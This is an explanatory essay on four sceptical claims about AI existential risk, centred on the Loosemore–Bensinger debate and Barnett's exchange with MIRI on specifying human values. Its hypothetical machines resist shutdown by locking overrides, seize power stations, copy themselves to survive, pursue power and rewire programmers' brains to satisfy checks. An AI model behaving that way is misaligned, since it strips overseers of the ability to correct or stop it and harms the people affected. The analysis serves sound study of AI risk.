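# "Too smart to misunderstand us" and three other claims in the public debate on AI risk

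## Four reasons given for not fearing advanced AI, and how they differ

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human. Some philosophers and computer scientists, among them Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think such a system could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others think the danger is remote or the idea of it confused, and they have mostly argued this in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any academic work that develops the sceptical arguments systematically.

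Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted some three dozen objections to fears about advanced AI into six groups. Many of them have nothing to do with how a machine would behave (that superintelligence is centuries away, for example, or that present harms matter more). Four common objections do concern the machine's behaviour: it would be too intelligent to misunderstand people, it would have no drives, its intelligence would make it moral, and it would cause a disaster only if it were malicious. The same person often makes several of these claims together, but they are separate, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

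### The case for catastrophe

In short form, the argument that the sceptics reject runs like this:

1. People build a very capable AI system.
2. The system pursues some goal.
3. That goal differs from what people want.
4. Pursuing the goal does great harm.
5. People cannot stop the system.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses three parts: superhuman systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be very bad by human standards, and so the future will probably be very bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six premises, which Thorstad (2026) labels and sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Two of them concern only whether people will be able to build such systems and have strong incentives to do so. The last is that the loss of human power would be a catastrophe, which the five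 steps above assume.

Step 2 is vaguer than it looks because, as Grace points out, "pursuing a goal" covers a wide range of behavior, from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Companies have an obvious reason to build systems that pursue goals, since a customer can then hand over an objective and leave the planning to the machine. But that doesn't obviously give them a reason to build anything as extreme as the second system, and the later steps are much easier to believe of that system than of a thermostat.

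Step 3 rests on the difficulty of saying everything one means. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, give the example of someone who asks a friend for coffee. That person does not expect a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, and does not have to mention either. If engineers must specify a machine's goal explicitly, they may leave out conditions like not taking the coffee from a stranger.

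A sceptic can defeat this argument by refuting any one of its five steps. But disaster could still come from accidents or misuse, which Swoboda and colleagues distinguish from systems with goals of their own. For example, a small group might use AI to design a pathogen, and the system might do exactly what the group asks.

### Understanding, caring and goals

Understanding what people want means having an accurate model of it. Caring about it, in the sense used here, means letting that model govern one's actions, and requires no feelings. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction, uses contraception to illustrate understanding without caring. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to children, but they use condoms anyway. It is also possible to care without understanding, as when a devoted but muddled assistant gets an employer's wishes wrong. The computer scientist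 Vincent Conitzer accordingly separates the problem of whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow instructions from the problem of whether it would take them too literally.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill one out, but people with very different ambitions do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with nearly all of those ambitions. The example also shows that an agent can pursue something steadily without feeling any urge to, although the word "drive" suggests one.

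Bostrom builds two theses on these terms. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. So there could be a superintelligence whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal is easy. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the clean split between intelligence and values, on the ground that intelligence evolved to help organisms stay alive.

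Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. A machine that calculates digits of pi and one that looks for a cancer cure don't value their own existence, but both have a reason to stay on because neither can make progress once switched off. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's wording conflates two claims. The first is that certain means would *help* with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will actually *pursue* those means. Money would help Thorstad with many things, for example, but Thorstad's other values rule out robbing banks to get it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth to the thesis as applied to power, but that it may not predict much about an agent whose final goals are unknown.

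Orthogonality supports step 3 of the case for catastrophe because it implies that high intelligence does not by itself guarantee a goal that people would like. Instrumental convergence supports steps 4 and 5, since it implies that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would have a reason to take resources that people need and to resist being switched off.

### The four claims and the steps they deny

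The misunderstanding objection is that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would be too intelligent to misunderstand what people wanted from it. It applies to step 3, that the machine's goal differs from what people want, and specifically to one explanation of the difference, that the machine misunderstood the request.

The no-drives claim is that machines will not seek power or survival, because such drives come from evolution, not intelligence. This denies step 5, that people cannot stop the system, because a machine with no interest in staying on would not stop anyone from switching it off. It also weakens step 4, since the machine would not try to acquire the means of doing great harm. Some sceptics deny step 2, that the system pursues a goal at all. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses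 whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

The moral convergence claim is that a sufficiently intelligent machine will come to have good values because it is intelligent. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gives the reasoning plainly: if some things really are worth pursuing and others are not, a mind vastly cleverer than any human would notice which, and if it were rational it would act accordingly. It would pursue pleasure instead of paperclips, for example. Like the misunderstanding objection, this claim targets step 3, but here the gap closes because the machine values what is good, not because it knows what people want. A machine with excellent values might still refuse much of what people ask. People probably treat the two claims as one partly because both bear on step 3.

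The malice claim is that an AI catastrophe would require hostile intent, in the machine or in its makers. People who make this claim reject the move from step 3 to step 4, in which a goal that is merely *different* is enough to cause great harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI kills all or nearly all humans by whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. Anyone who holds the malice claim must hold that the remaining category, deaths that nobody intended, is empty.

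These four claims often appear with a fifth, the designer-competence claim, which is that engineers able to build a superintelligence would not give it a dangerous objective or deploy it untested. If so, engineers would never take steps 1 to 3 together: build a very capable system, set it to work on a goal, and get the goal badly wrong. Because the claim is about people, their past behavior is direct evidence about it. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite 2023 remarks by Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, that companies would not give agency to systems as hard to control as language models, or connect them to the internet to do as they liked. They answer with the example of Truth Terminal, a language model whose operator ran it in a loop and let it post whatever it produced on Twitter. This one case refutes a flat prediction that nobody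 would do such a thing, but it does not prove that engineers are generally reckless. It is also no evidence about whether machines will have drives or become moral.

### A dam, a town and four questions

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, mentions an AI that floods a town while keeping the water behind a dam at a set level. This could happen if engineers put a controller in charge of the dam's gates and made its objective function, the quantity it is built to maximize, closeness to the set level. When heavy rain filled the reservoir, the controller would open every gate, keeping the water exactly at the set level but flooding the town downstream.

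An ordinary controller has no model of people, so it could not have predicted that they would object. The misunderstanding objection concerns a far more capable controller, which could work out in detail what the engineers would say if they saw the gates opening. Even if it did so, the town would still flood unless the engineers' wishes affected the quantity the controller maximises, and in this example they don't.

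The controller wanted something only in the thin sense that it steered the water towards a level. It had no drive to survive or gain power, and it needed neither to flood the town that night. The no-drives claim could therefore be entirely right about this machine, and the town would still be under water. Drives matter more a few minutes later, when an operator runs for the manual override to close the gates. Closing them would let the water rise, which conflicts with the controller's goal. If the controller can plan that far ahead and has some way to lock the override, its goal gives it a reason to do so. The no-drives claim is really about whether real machines would act on reasons of that kind.

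Whether the controller judged the flooding to be wrong is a separate question from whether it knew that people would object. A health inspector who closes a restaurant knows that the owner objects but does not think the closure is wrong. The controller may have made no moral judgement at all. More strangely, it may have classed the flooding as wrong and opened the gates anyway, as a person can recite a rule while breaking it. To save the town, it would have had to recognise that the flooding was wrong and hold back for that reason. The moral convergence claim predicts that sufficiently intelligent machines will do both.

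The controller did not mean harm. The deaths were neither its goal nor a means to it, and it would have opened the same gates by the same amount if the town had been empty. The case would be different if a saboteur had typed in the level, hoping for a flood. A defender of the malice claim can accept all this and reply that killing everyone, unlike flooding one town, would take persistence against people who were fighting back, and that an indifferent system would not persist in that way. The reply is fair, and it shows that the disagreement is about scale, since accidents plainly happen without malice.

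One may also ask who connected the thing to the gates without first trying it on a rainstorm. That question is for the engineers.

### Four machines that pull the claims apart

The four claims are distinct ideas, because one can be true while another is false. Four imaginary machines illustrate this. Each example assumes that every very capable machine is like the one described.

Suppose first that the controller at the dam understands the town's wishes perfectly. It also takes over the nearby power stations so that nobody can cut its power. Its intelligence has given it no moral concern, and it floods whole river basins in maintaining its water levels, though it bears no ill will. In this case the misunderstanding objection is true and the other three claims are false.

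A hypothetical climate machine is built only to cool the planet. It misreads the request as calling for far more cooling than people want, and spreads enough reflective dust to cause a worldwide famine. Then it shuts itself down on schedule. The no-drives claim holds, because the machine never sought power or survival. But it misunderstood the request, its great intelligence had not made it good, and nobody was hostile.

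A hypothetical medical machine reasons its way to real benevolence. It acquires hospitals and money and guards itself against shutdown so that it can heal more people. But it mistakes patients' complaints about pain for informed consent to never feel anything again, and it puts a sedative in every country's water supply. Its values are good because it is intelligent, as the moral convergence claim requires, yet it misunderstands people, seeks power, and causes a catastrophe without malice.

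Of the four claims, only the malice claim is true of the last machine, which works in a laboratory. It misunderstands requests, hoards computing time, copies itself to survive and has no morals. But its mistakes and hoarding stay small, and the technicians fix the damage every time. It could help start a plague only if someone set out to start one.

These machines are contrived and are no guide to what engineers will build, but they show that none of the four claims implies any other, and that refuting three of them does not refute the fourth. However, a machine that both understood people and had good values would have few ways to cause a catastrophe by accident, so anyone who accepts both the misunderstanding objection and the moral convergence claim already has most of the grounds for accepting the malice claim.

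### Why people run them together

All four claims conclude that there is little to fear, and a listener who remembers the conclusion can easily forget which argument led to it. Careful writers on the other side of the debate distinguish them. Yampolskiy has separate entries for the objection that a capable AI will not make dumb mistakes, the objection that drives have to be programmed in, and the idea that superintelligence is benevolence. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of their book, likewise list the question of what motive an AI would have for killing people separately from the question of whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that it ought to help them.

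The claims are harder to separate in conversation. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, said of a future superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". This appears to be a claim about caring, but it could be true for different reasons. Perhaps a system that intelligent could not fail to understand what people value, and understanding would be enough to make it care. Perhaps intelligence brings morality with it, or perhaps the designers would make sure the system cared. The reply that knowing is not the same as caring addresses only the first of these reasons.

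## The claim that a very intelligent machine could not misunderstand us

The misunderstanding objection is usually a reply to a story in which a machine carries out an instruction in a way nobody wanted. In one example, engineers tell a superintelligent machine to make people happy, and it puts everyone on Earth on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Sceptics reply that a machine clever enough to do that to billions of unwilling people would surely know that they didn't want it.

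People have used this retort to argue for three conclusions. The weakest is that the machine will know what its makers meant by "happy". A stronger one is that it will therefore do what they meant. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued for a third, that a machine that reasoned so badly about happiness would reason badly about other subjects too, and so could not outwit anybody.

Almost nobody disputes that a very intelligent machine would understand what people want, and people who fear AI have their own reason to accept this. To get around human resistance, a machine would have to predict what people will do, and it could hardly do that without a good idea of what they want. People disagree about whether the machine would obey and about Loosemore's argument.

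### From knowing to obeying

The argument that the machine will do what people meant is short:

1. A machine intelligent enough to be dangerous will know what people meant by their instructions.
2. A machine that knows what people meant will do what they meant.
3. So a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous will do what people meant.

The first premise is the same as the modest conclusion, so the argument depends on the second, which is not true of minds in general. A tax lawyer, for example, can know exactly what a legislature meant by a badly drafted clause and still make a living by exploiting its literal wording.

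The second premise makes more sense as a prediction about engineering. If the machine is going to know what people mean, its makers don't have to spell out their wishes. They can program it to do whatever they mean and let it work out the details. One sceptic proposed fixing the machine that kills people to make paperclips by programming it to make paperclips "in the way that I mean". On this reading, engineers still have to make the machine do what it knows people mean, and the sceptic expects this to be easy.

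### Loosemore's argument

In a 2012 essay, "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", Loosemore was not betting on that. Suppose a machine cannot tell the difference between maximizing human pleasure and putting all humans on a drip. Then, Loosemore wrote, it will miss most of the other subtle facts about the world as well, such as what a million amps would do to its own circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. A machine that confused would never have become powerful. The steps are roughly these:

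1. People give a machine the goal of making humans happy.
2. The machine concludes that a forced dopamine drip would achieve this, and keeps to that conclusion while the whole human race tells it otherwise.
3. Only badly broken reasoning could reach such a conclusion and keep to it.
4. The machine uses the same reasoning for everything else, including its plans for defeating people who try to switch it off.
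5. So those plans would be badly broken too, and people could stop it.

Loosemore's argument is about competence, and at no point in it does the machine do as it is told because it understands. The argument bears more on step 5 of the case for catastrophe, where people can't stop the machine, than on step 3, where the machine's goal differs from what people want.

Others have made similar arguments. Pinker later complained of imagined machines that are both brilliant and imbecilic. Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these threaten individual people but not humanity. The ordinary dam controller described earlier fits that view well, since it had no model of what a town is and flooded only one town.

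### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, answered Loosemore in 2013 with an essay called "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". It opens with a parody in which the narrator asks a superintelligence to fulfil the narrator's values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The narrator reasons that the machine can't have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, because then it wouldn't be a superintelligence. Nor can it have hated the narrator, because nobody built it to hate. The narrator concludes that the disaster is impossible and the world is saved.

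The narrator has overlooked a fourth possibility, which is that the machine understands the wish perfectly, has the power to grant it, and bears no grudge, but doesn't care what the narrator meant.

Bensinger accepts that a superintelligence should understand a wish even better than the person who made it, but denies that this understanding will make it obey. Its picture of the world will include an accurate account of human values, while its actions depend on its utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome and so determines which outcomes the machine works toward. The machine can understand human values without those values affecting the scores.

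Besides arguing that a machine would not obey simply because it understood us, Bensinger argues that engineers could not easily *make* it obey. In Bensinger's scenario, programmers write a "seed", a program much simpler than a superintelligence, which improves its own code until it becomes one. The seed needs a utility function from the start, when neither it nor its programmers fully understand human values. Later it will understand them, and it will also know that its programmers would have written different code if they had foreseen the result. But its original utility function will determine what it does with this knowledge, and that function may give no weight to the programmers' regret.

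Bensinger argues that programmers can't avoid the problem of making the machine safe by telling the seed to replace its values with better ones as soon as it is clever enough to find them. They would have to code that instruction too, including a test for recognizing better values. If the test is slightly off, the seed will follow it and adopt the wrong values. If the programmers do manage to write a reliable test, they will have already solved the safety problem.

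The same goes for programming the machine to follow the real meaning of whatever people say. Bensinger compares this with two other approaches, coding particular human preferences by hand and programming the machine to discover those preferences and satisfy them. Relying on language adds a step that can fail. The seed may be too simple to understand the instruction "start grasping my meaning". "Meaning" may be thousands of different problems instead of one, and solving them may require a theory of human preferences anyway. Even a machine that understands a request could carry it out in many different ways. The programmers also can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write the seed.

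Most of these objections are only about what may be difficult, and Bensinger concedes that following meaning might not be the worst route. They show that the second premise of the obedience argument describes work that someone has to do early, but not that engineers would fail at it.

Bensinger also gives reasons to expect people to build a powerful machine before they finish that job. Far more researchers work on capability than on safety, and people have many motives to build intelligent machines because intelligence is useful for nearly any goal. Capability can also grow from a crude start, since a program slightly better than a human at improving programs can build on each improvement, whereas a program with half-right values has no similar tendency to drift toward fully right ones. Humans can write software fairly well but have not worked out ethics, so being good at programming doesn't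 require understanding ethics.

### "I did not advocate" that

In the discussion under the essay, Loosemore replied that Bensinger had rebutted an argument Loosemore never made. Bensinger had presented the sceptic as claiming that we can make a machine safe by telling it to be friendly, because a machine that doesn't understand the instruction is too stupid to hurt anyone, and one that does is easy to make comply. Loosemore said that Loosemore's 2012 essay made no such claim and was not about how to make AI safe. It criticised the idea of a machine that talks nonsense about happiness but is flawlessly brilliant about everything else. Loosemore asked why anyone would expect such a machine to fail the easy test "like a village idiot" and then pass all the hard ones.

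The complaint is partly fair. Loosemore's argument does not depend on a machine complying because it understands, and most of Bensinger's essay is about compliance. But the wording of the 2012 essay encouraged the confusion. It described a machine that "could not understand" the difference between pleasure and a drip, and the natural answer is that the machine could understand it perfectly well. Loosemore eventually restated the argument without the phrases that Bensinger had answered.

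In the restated version, a machine tells its makers that its goal is to produce a certain class of results in the world. They inspect the goal code and find that it matches this description. Everything goes well until the machine announces that its goal code now calls for an action that violates every feature of that class. Loosemore argued that a machine that saw nothing wrong with this would be incoherent.

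The shocking action contradicts the machine's goal only if the code really did aim at the results the machine had described, and the makers could have been wrong about that when they inspected it. Perhaps the code always aimed at something else that had looked the same in every situation so far, in which case the action fits the machine's actual goal exactly. Loosemore responded that this changes the story. He said the people who warn about the dopamine drip had described a machine that *sincerely* pursues human happiness and sincerely believes the drip will provide it, and that he was only holding them to that description.

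### What the warnings described

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes several of the texts it attacks, and they don't all describe the same machine. The nanny of the title is a machine that the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined in the *New Yorker* in 2012. It is programmed to maximize human pleasure and puts everybody on the drip. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI had written of a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that might still rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. On a plain reading, Muehlhauser's machine means well and is making a terrible mistake, and Loosemore was entitled to ask how a superintelligence could make it.

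Loosemore's paper also discusses a different example, from Yudkowsky. Suppose engineers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then build a powerful AI whose goal is to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. The AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely distinguish a tiny drawing from a human being. It could, but its goal doesn't depend on that distinction. The network that scores the pictures is separate from the AI's knowledge of the world, so the AI may know exactly what it is making while the network still scores it as a smile. Yudkowsky called this a technical failure, in which code runs as written but doesn't do what the programmers thought it would.

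Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, likewise locate the difficulty in specifying what people want before the machine grows beyond control. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values. Loosemore's criticism therefore applies to the looser versions of the story. In the more careful versions, the machine understands happiness correctly but has a goal that doesn't quite match it.

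### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

In a 2014 paper, Loosemore goes further than the essay and argues that the frightening stories all assume one kind of design, "Canonical Logical AI". Such a machine stores its knowledge as explicit statements, derives new ones by logical rules, and has a separate module that holds its goals and works to maximize expected utility. Loosemore thinks people who imagine such machines also assume, usually without noticing, that the machines obey a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Under this doctrine, a machine that has reached a conclusion will not consider that its reasoning may be wrong, whatever evidence people show it.

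According to the paper, a superintelligence could not accept this doctrine because it would know too much about its own limits. It would know that many of its abstract terms have no sharp meaning, that new information can overturn old knowledge, and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that its reasoning software changes from time to time and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of computing power. Loosemore imagines the engineers pointing all this out to the nanny and telling it that the drip is an example of such an error. The scenario works only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care, which in Loosemore's view means that it knows it is fallible but acts as though it were not.

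The paper ends by predicting that if someone did build a machine like this, it would notice the contradiction in its own design and repair it by turning itself into what Loosemore calls a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", which has no single goal statement that could go wrong. In this design, many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. A plan like the drip would clash with thousands of things the system knew about people, so the system would settle on another plan. Loosemore says that nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive in 2014 were all intelligences of the swarm kind.

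Those seven billion humans are weaker evidence than they seem, because they share an evolutionary history and much the same social emotions. They reveal little about a swarm machine that developed differently. Many of them have also deliberately done terrible things to other people. Bensinger's essay includes the remark that most humans, given unlimited power, would do great harm without intending to.

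The paper also proposes a safeguard, "checking code" that compares what the machine plans to do with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains first. In the longer 2015 version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore adds that Yudkowsky had, without saying so, put efficiency above all the machine's other directives, and that engineers could rank it lower.

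Loosemore is right that a strict rule of asking first would forbid the machine from rewiring somebody's brain without asking. But the machine in Yudkowsky's example has no such rule. It is built to maximize the programmers' satisfaction, and altering their brains increases it. Engineers who wanted Loosemore's rule instead would have to decide what counts as asking, which is hard because a machine that understands people well could describe almost any plan in a way that would get people to approve it.

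### Is there a contradiction?

Suppose engineers want people to be happy and program a machine to maximize the concentration of dopamine in human brains. The machine prepares to put people on dopamine drips, and they tell it that this will not make them happy. It may have the best theory of human happiness ever devised and agree that they will hate the drips. But its objective is to maximize dopamine, so this knowledge gives it no reason to stop. The machine could still use the knowledge to predict who will try to remove the needles.

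Loosemore's third premise is false of this machine. The machine's conclusion that the drip will raise dopamine levels is correct, so there is no faulty reasoning to spread to its other plans. A chess program is a simpler example. If we change its scoring so that being checkmated counts as a win, it will make moves that look insane to anyone who thinks it is trying to win in the ordinary way. But it will search just as many moves ahead as before, and an opponent who doesn't want to checkmate it may have trouble avoiding it.

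The machine's knowledge of its own fallibility doesn't change this. Nearly all the limits on Loosemore's list are reasons to doubt a belief or a calculation. A machine that accounted for them would recheck its doses, but it would not start to doubt whether dopamine was its goal, because that isn't a belief about the world that evidence could overturn. Vague terms are the exception. If the code contained the word "happiness" and directed the machine to find out what people mean by it, the machine ought to distrust its first interpretation, and the protests of the entire human race would be excellent evidence against that interpretation. Going ahead with the drip would then be a gross error, and Loosemore's argument would fully apply.

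So the argument holds only if engineers have already given the machine a goal that defers to what people mean. Bensinger's reply therefore applies to Loosemore's argument, even though it was aimed at something else. The timing argument is about how hard it is to meet that condition.

A comment under the 2015 version, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, makes a related objection and answers no to the question in the title. It argues that Yudkowsky's imagined machine listens to the protests and updates its beliefs, but carries on because the protests have no bearing on its goal. The machine does not have to be certain of anything to do this.

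Loosemore replied that the doctrine was only a label for behavior that Yudkowsky and others had plainly described, but its meaning shifted in the discussion that followed. The paper describes a machine that can't consider that its reasoning may be wrong, whereas in the discussion Loosemore accepted a description closer to a machine that realizes its plan is dumb and is "tragically compelled" to carry it out anyway. This second machine is no more self-contradictory than a smoker who knows the risks. It closely resembles Bensinger's genie, although that genie doesn't see carrying out the plan as tragic.

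The remaining disagreement was factual. Loosemore granted that certain planning mechanisms would produce the crazy behavior, but maintained that nobody could develop one into a superintelligence, because it would behave absurdly throughout its development and never learn enough about the world to be a threat. This seems a better argument than the charge of contradiction, and engineers surely would notice some wrong goals early. For example, a weak dopamine machine might hand out drugs.

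But other wrong goals would not show up so soon. A weak machine with the goal of producing smiles cannot tile the galaxy with smiley faces, and may do best by telling good jokes. Yudkowsky makes this point in his passage on the example, where the AI seems to work well during development and goes wrong only once it is smarter than its programmers. Testing can remove goals that lead to absurd behavior in a weak machine, but whether it removes the others depends on how much the machine's later options differ from its earlier ones.

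The prediction that the machine would repair itself has a similar gap. A machine that chooses its modifications by their expected effect on dopamine levels would fix a bug in its arithmetic if the bug led to lower dopamine levels. By the same standard, it would reject a modification that made it respect people's wishes. Loosemore could answer that a real intelligence might not choose its modifications that way, which is possible. The claim that a machine will protect its original goal is true of a particular design, not of every conceivable mind. But a machine free to revise its goals wouldn't necessarily revise them toward what people want.

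### Hand-written goals and trained systems

Bensinger's 2013 essay assumes that programmers write a goal into the machine. This makes the slogan *The genie doesn't care* slightly misleading. As *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) points out, the machine in the essay cares a great deal about the utility function it received and follows it exactly. It is indifferent only to what the programmers hoped the function would capture.

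Developers don't write a utility function of that kind for a modern language model. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure. The network may have no separate part that contains its goal, and nobody can simply inspect it to find out what that goal is. Loosemore's guess about architecture therefore looks rather good. Loosemore wrote that swarm systems had more in common with neural networks than with logical AI, and the industry went on to build neural networks.

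The timing argument is also weaker than it was. Bensinger assumed that the programmers would have to set the machine's goal before it could understand what they meant, but language models came to understand ordinary instructions while they were still weak enough to retrain. In a remark quoted in the 2023 essay, Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither Bensinger nor Yudkowsky had predicted such language ability so early.

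The distinction between knowing and caring doesn't depend on hand-written code, however. The smile detector in Yudkowsky's example was a trained network, so its problem came from the training pictures rather than from a programmer's bad definition of a smile. The pictures included no microscopic smiley faces, so nothing in training settled how the network should classify them. In its 2017 research agenda, which the same 2023 essay quotes, MIRI assumed that engineers would have machines learn human values from data, much as they learn to recognize cats. MIRI still insisted that a system able to work out the intended goals must also be deliberately built to pursue them.

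For trained systems, then, the worry is about generalization, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Training rewards doing what people mean, but it may also reward doing what people will approve of, and in most training examples the two lead to the same behavior. A system could learn to do either one, even if it understood the difference perfectly.

Nate Soares gave a warning of this kind on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025. The interviewer suggested that current AIs do roughly what people want most of the time, and asked why that shouldn't give people hope. Soares replied that even if an AI mostly does what people want during training, slight deviations while it is weak can become very large ones once it is smarter. He supports this mainly with the analogy to human evolution behind the contraception example earlier. The analogy shows that training on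 one thing *can* produce a mind that pursues another. It is a poor guide to how often that will happen in AI, because evolution had no intended result and no way to check humans against one. Engineers can test whether a system does what people mean or only pleases them, and retrain it if it fails, though they can catch such failures only in the situations they think to test.

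## Whether language models that grasp human values refute the earlier warnings

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to most moral questions and usually did what people meant, even when they worded a request badly. That October, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this was evidence against some of MIRI's older warnings. He wrote that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had treated human values as very hard to specify, but GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an ordinary person.

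The warnings could have been about any of three difficulties:

- Understanding: getting a machine to have an accurate model of what people value.
- Specification: getting a function that people can use, which takes a description of an outcome and returns a score that matches human judgment.
- Caring: getting a machine to act on those values.

A restaurant critic can know good food from bad, publish honest ratings that anyone can use, and still live on potato chips. The critic understands what good food is and has specified it for others, but doesn't care about eating it.

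Barnett's claim was about specifying human values. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about maximizing human value. But a machine that understands what people value might lie about it or stay silent, so its understanding alone doesn't give people a function they can use to score outcomes. GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a more capable model how good an outcome was and use its answer as the score.

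### The mother in the burning building

Much of the dispute is about how to read Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time until a chosen outcome occurs. Because the Pump doesn't take instructions in English, its owner holds up a photograph so that the scanners can pick out the mother, then sets the Pump to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The Pump's settings rate this outcome highly because it moves her far from the building's center.

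The owner could rule out explosions, but then the mother might fall from a second-story window and break her neck. The owner would also prefer that she escape without burns, and that a firefighter rather than a giant purple monster lead her out. The owner would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though with sadness. Yudkowsky concluded that there is no safe wish "smaller than an entire human morality".

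In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay, complaining that people were citing it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. According to the note, the example is about the algorithmic complexity of human values (roughly, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them), not about an AI. That complexity matters to AI because it affects how much people would have to get a superintelligence to *want*.

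The note is right about understanding. The Pump understands nothing, and the essay never suggests that a clever machine would be equally ignorant. But the essay is plainly about specification too, since the owner's problem is that every formula leaves something out. It also sets an ordinary person's standard, because Yudkowsky wrote about capturing all the judgments "you would make", not those of an ideal moral philosopher. GPT-4 could have given the owner one of those judgments, that blowing up the building was a bad plan.

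### What the earlier texts called hard

Barnett supported the historical claim with quotations from Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI, and Soares added another in reply. Some of the quotations come from Arbital, a website with reference articles on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. The main passages are sorted below.

| Passage | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007: no wish is safe unless it includes a whole human morality | Specification |
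| Yudkowsky, 2007: a safe genie must share the values behind the wish | Caring |
| Yudkowsky, 2010: praise for the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" | Understanding |
| Soares, 2016: safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task" | Specification |
| Soares, 2016: a machine that understands its designers' intentions might not act on them | Caring |
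| Soares, 2017: Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and leaves out other things he cares about, so the broom floods the room | Specification |
| MIRI, 2017: writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is implausible, if not impossible | Specification |
| MIRI, 2017: builders must deliberately make a system pursue the goals it has worked out | Caring |
| Arbital, about 2017: a function from a physical description of the universe to its true value would probably solve "the whole problem" of value identification | Specification |
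| Soares, in a later post: most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all | Caring |

Only the 2010 remark is about understanding, and it concerns how late machines would learn English, not whether they would learn it.

Barnett was right that MIRI's writers had presented specifying human values as hard, but they had also presented getting a machine to care about those values as hard. In the 2017 talk, Soares described the critical work as designing a good process for learning values and then making sure that the machine really maximizes the result.

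### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought, since 1996, that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, and getting anything into them reliably is the uncertain step. In his view, better prediction does little to solve that problem.

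Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise about prediction, and suggested that Yudkowsky was replying to a stock character. Ten years earlier, Bensinger had similarly answered a claim about obedience that Loosemore had not made. Yudkowsky's reply still bears on Barnett's conclusion, because a perfect scoring function would be of limited use if nobody could make a machine aim for high scores.

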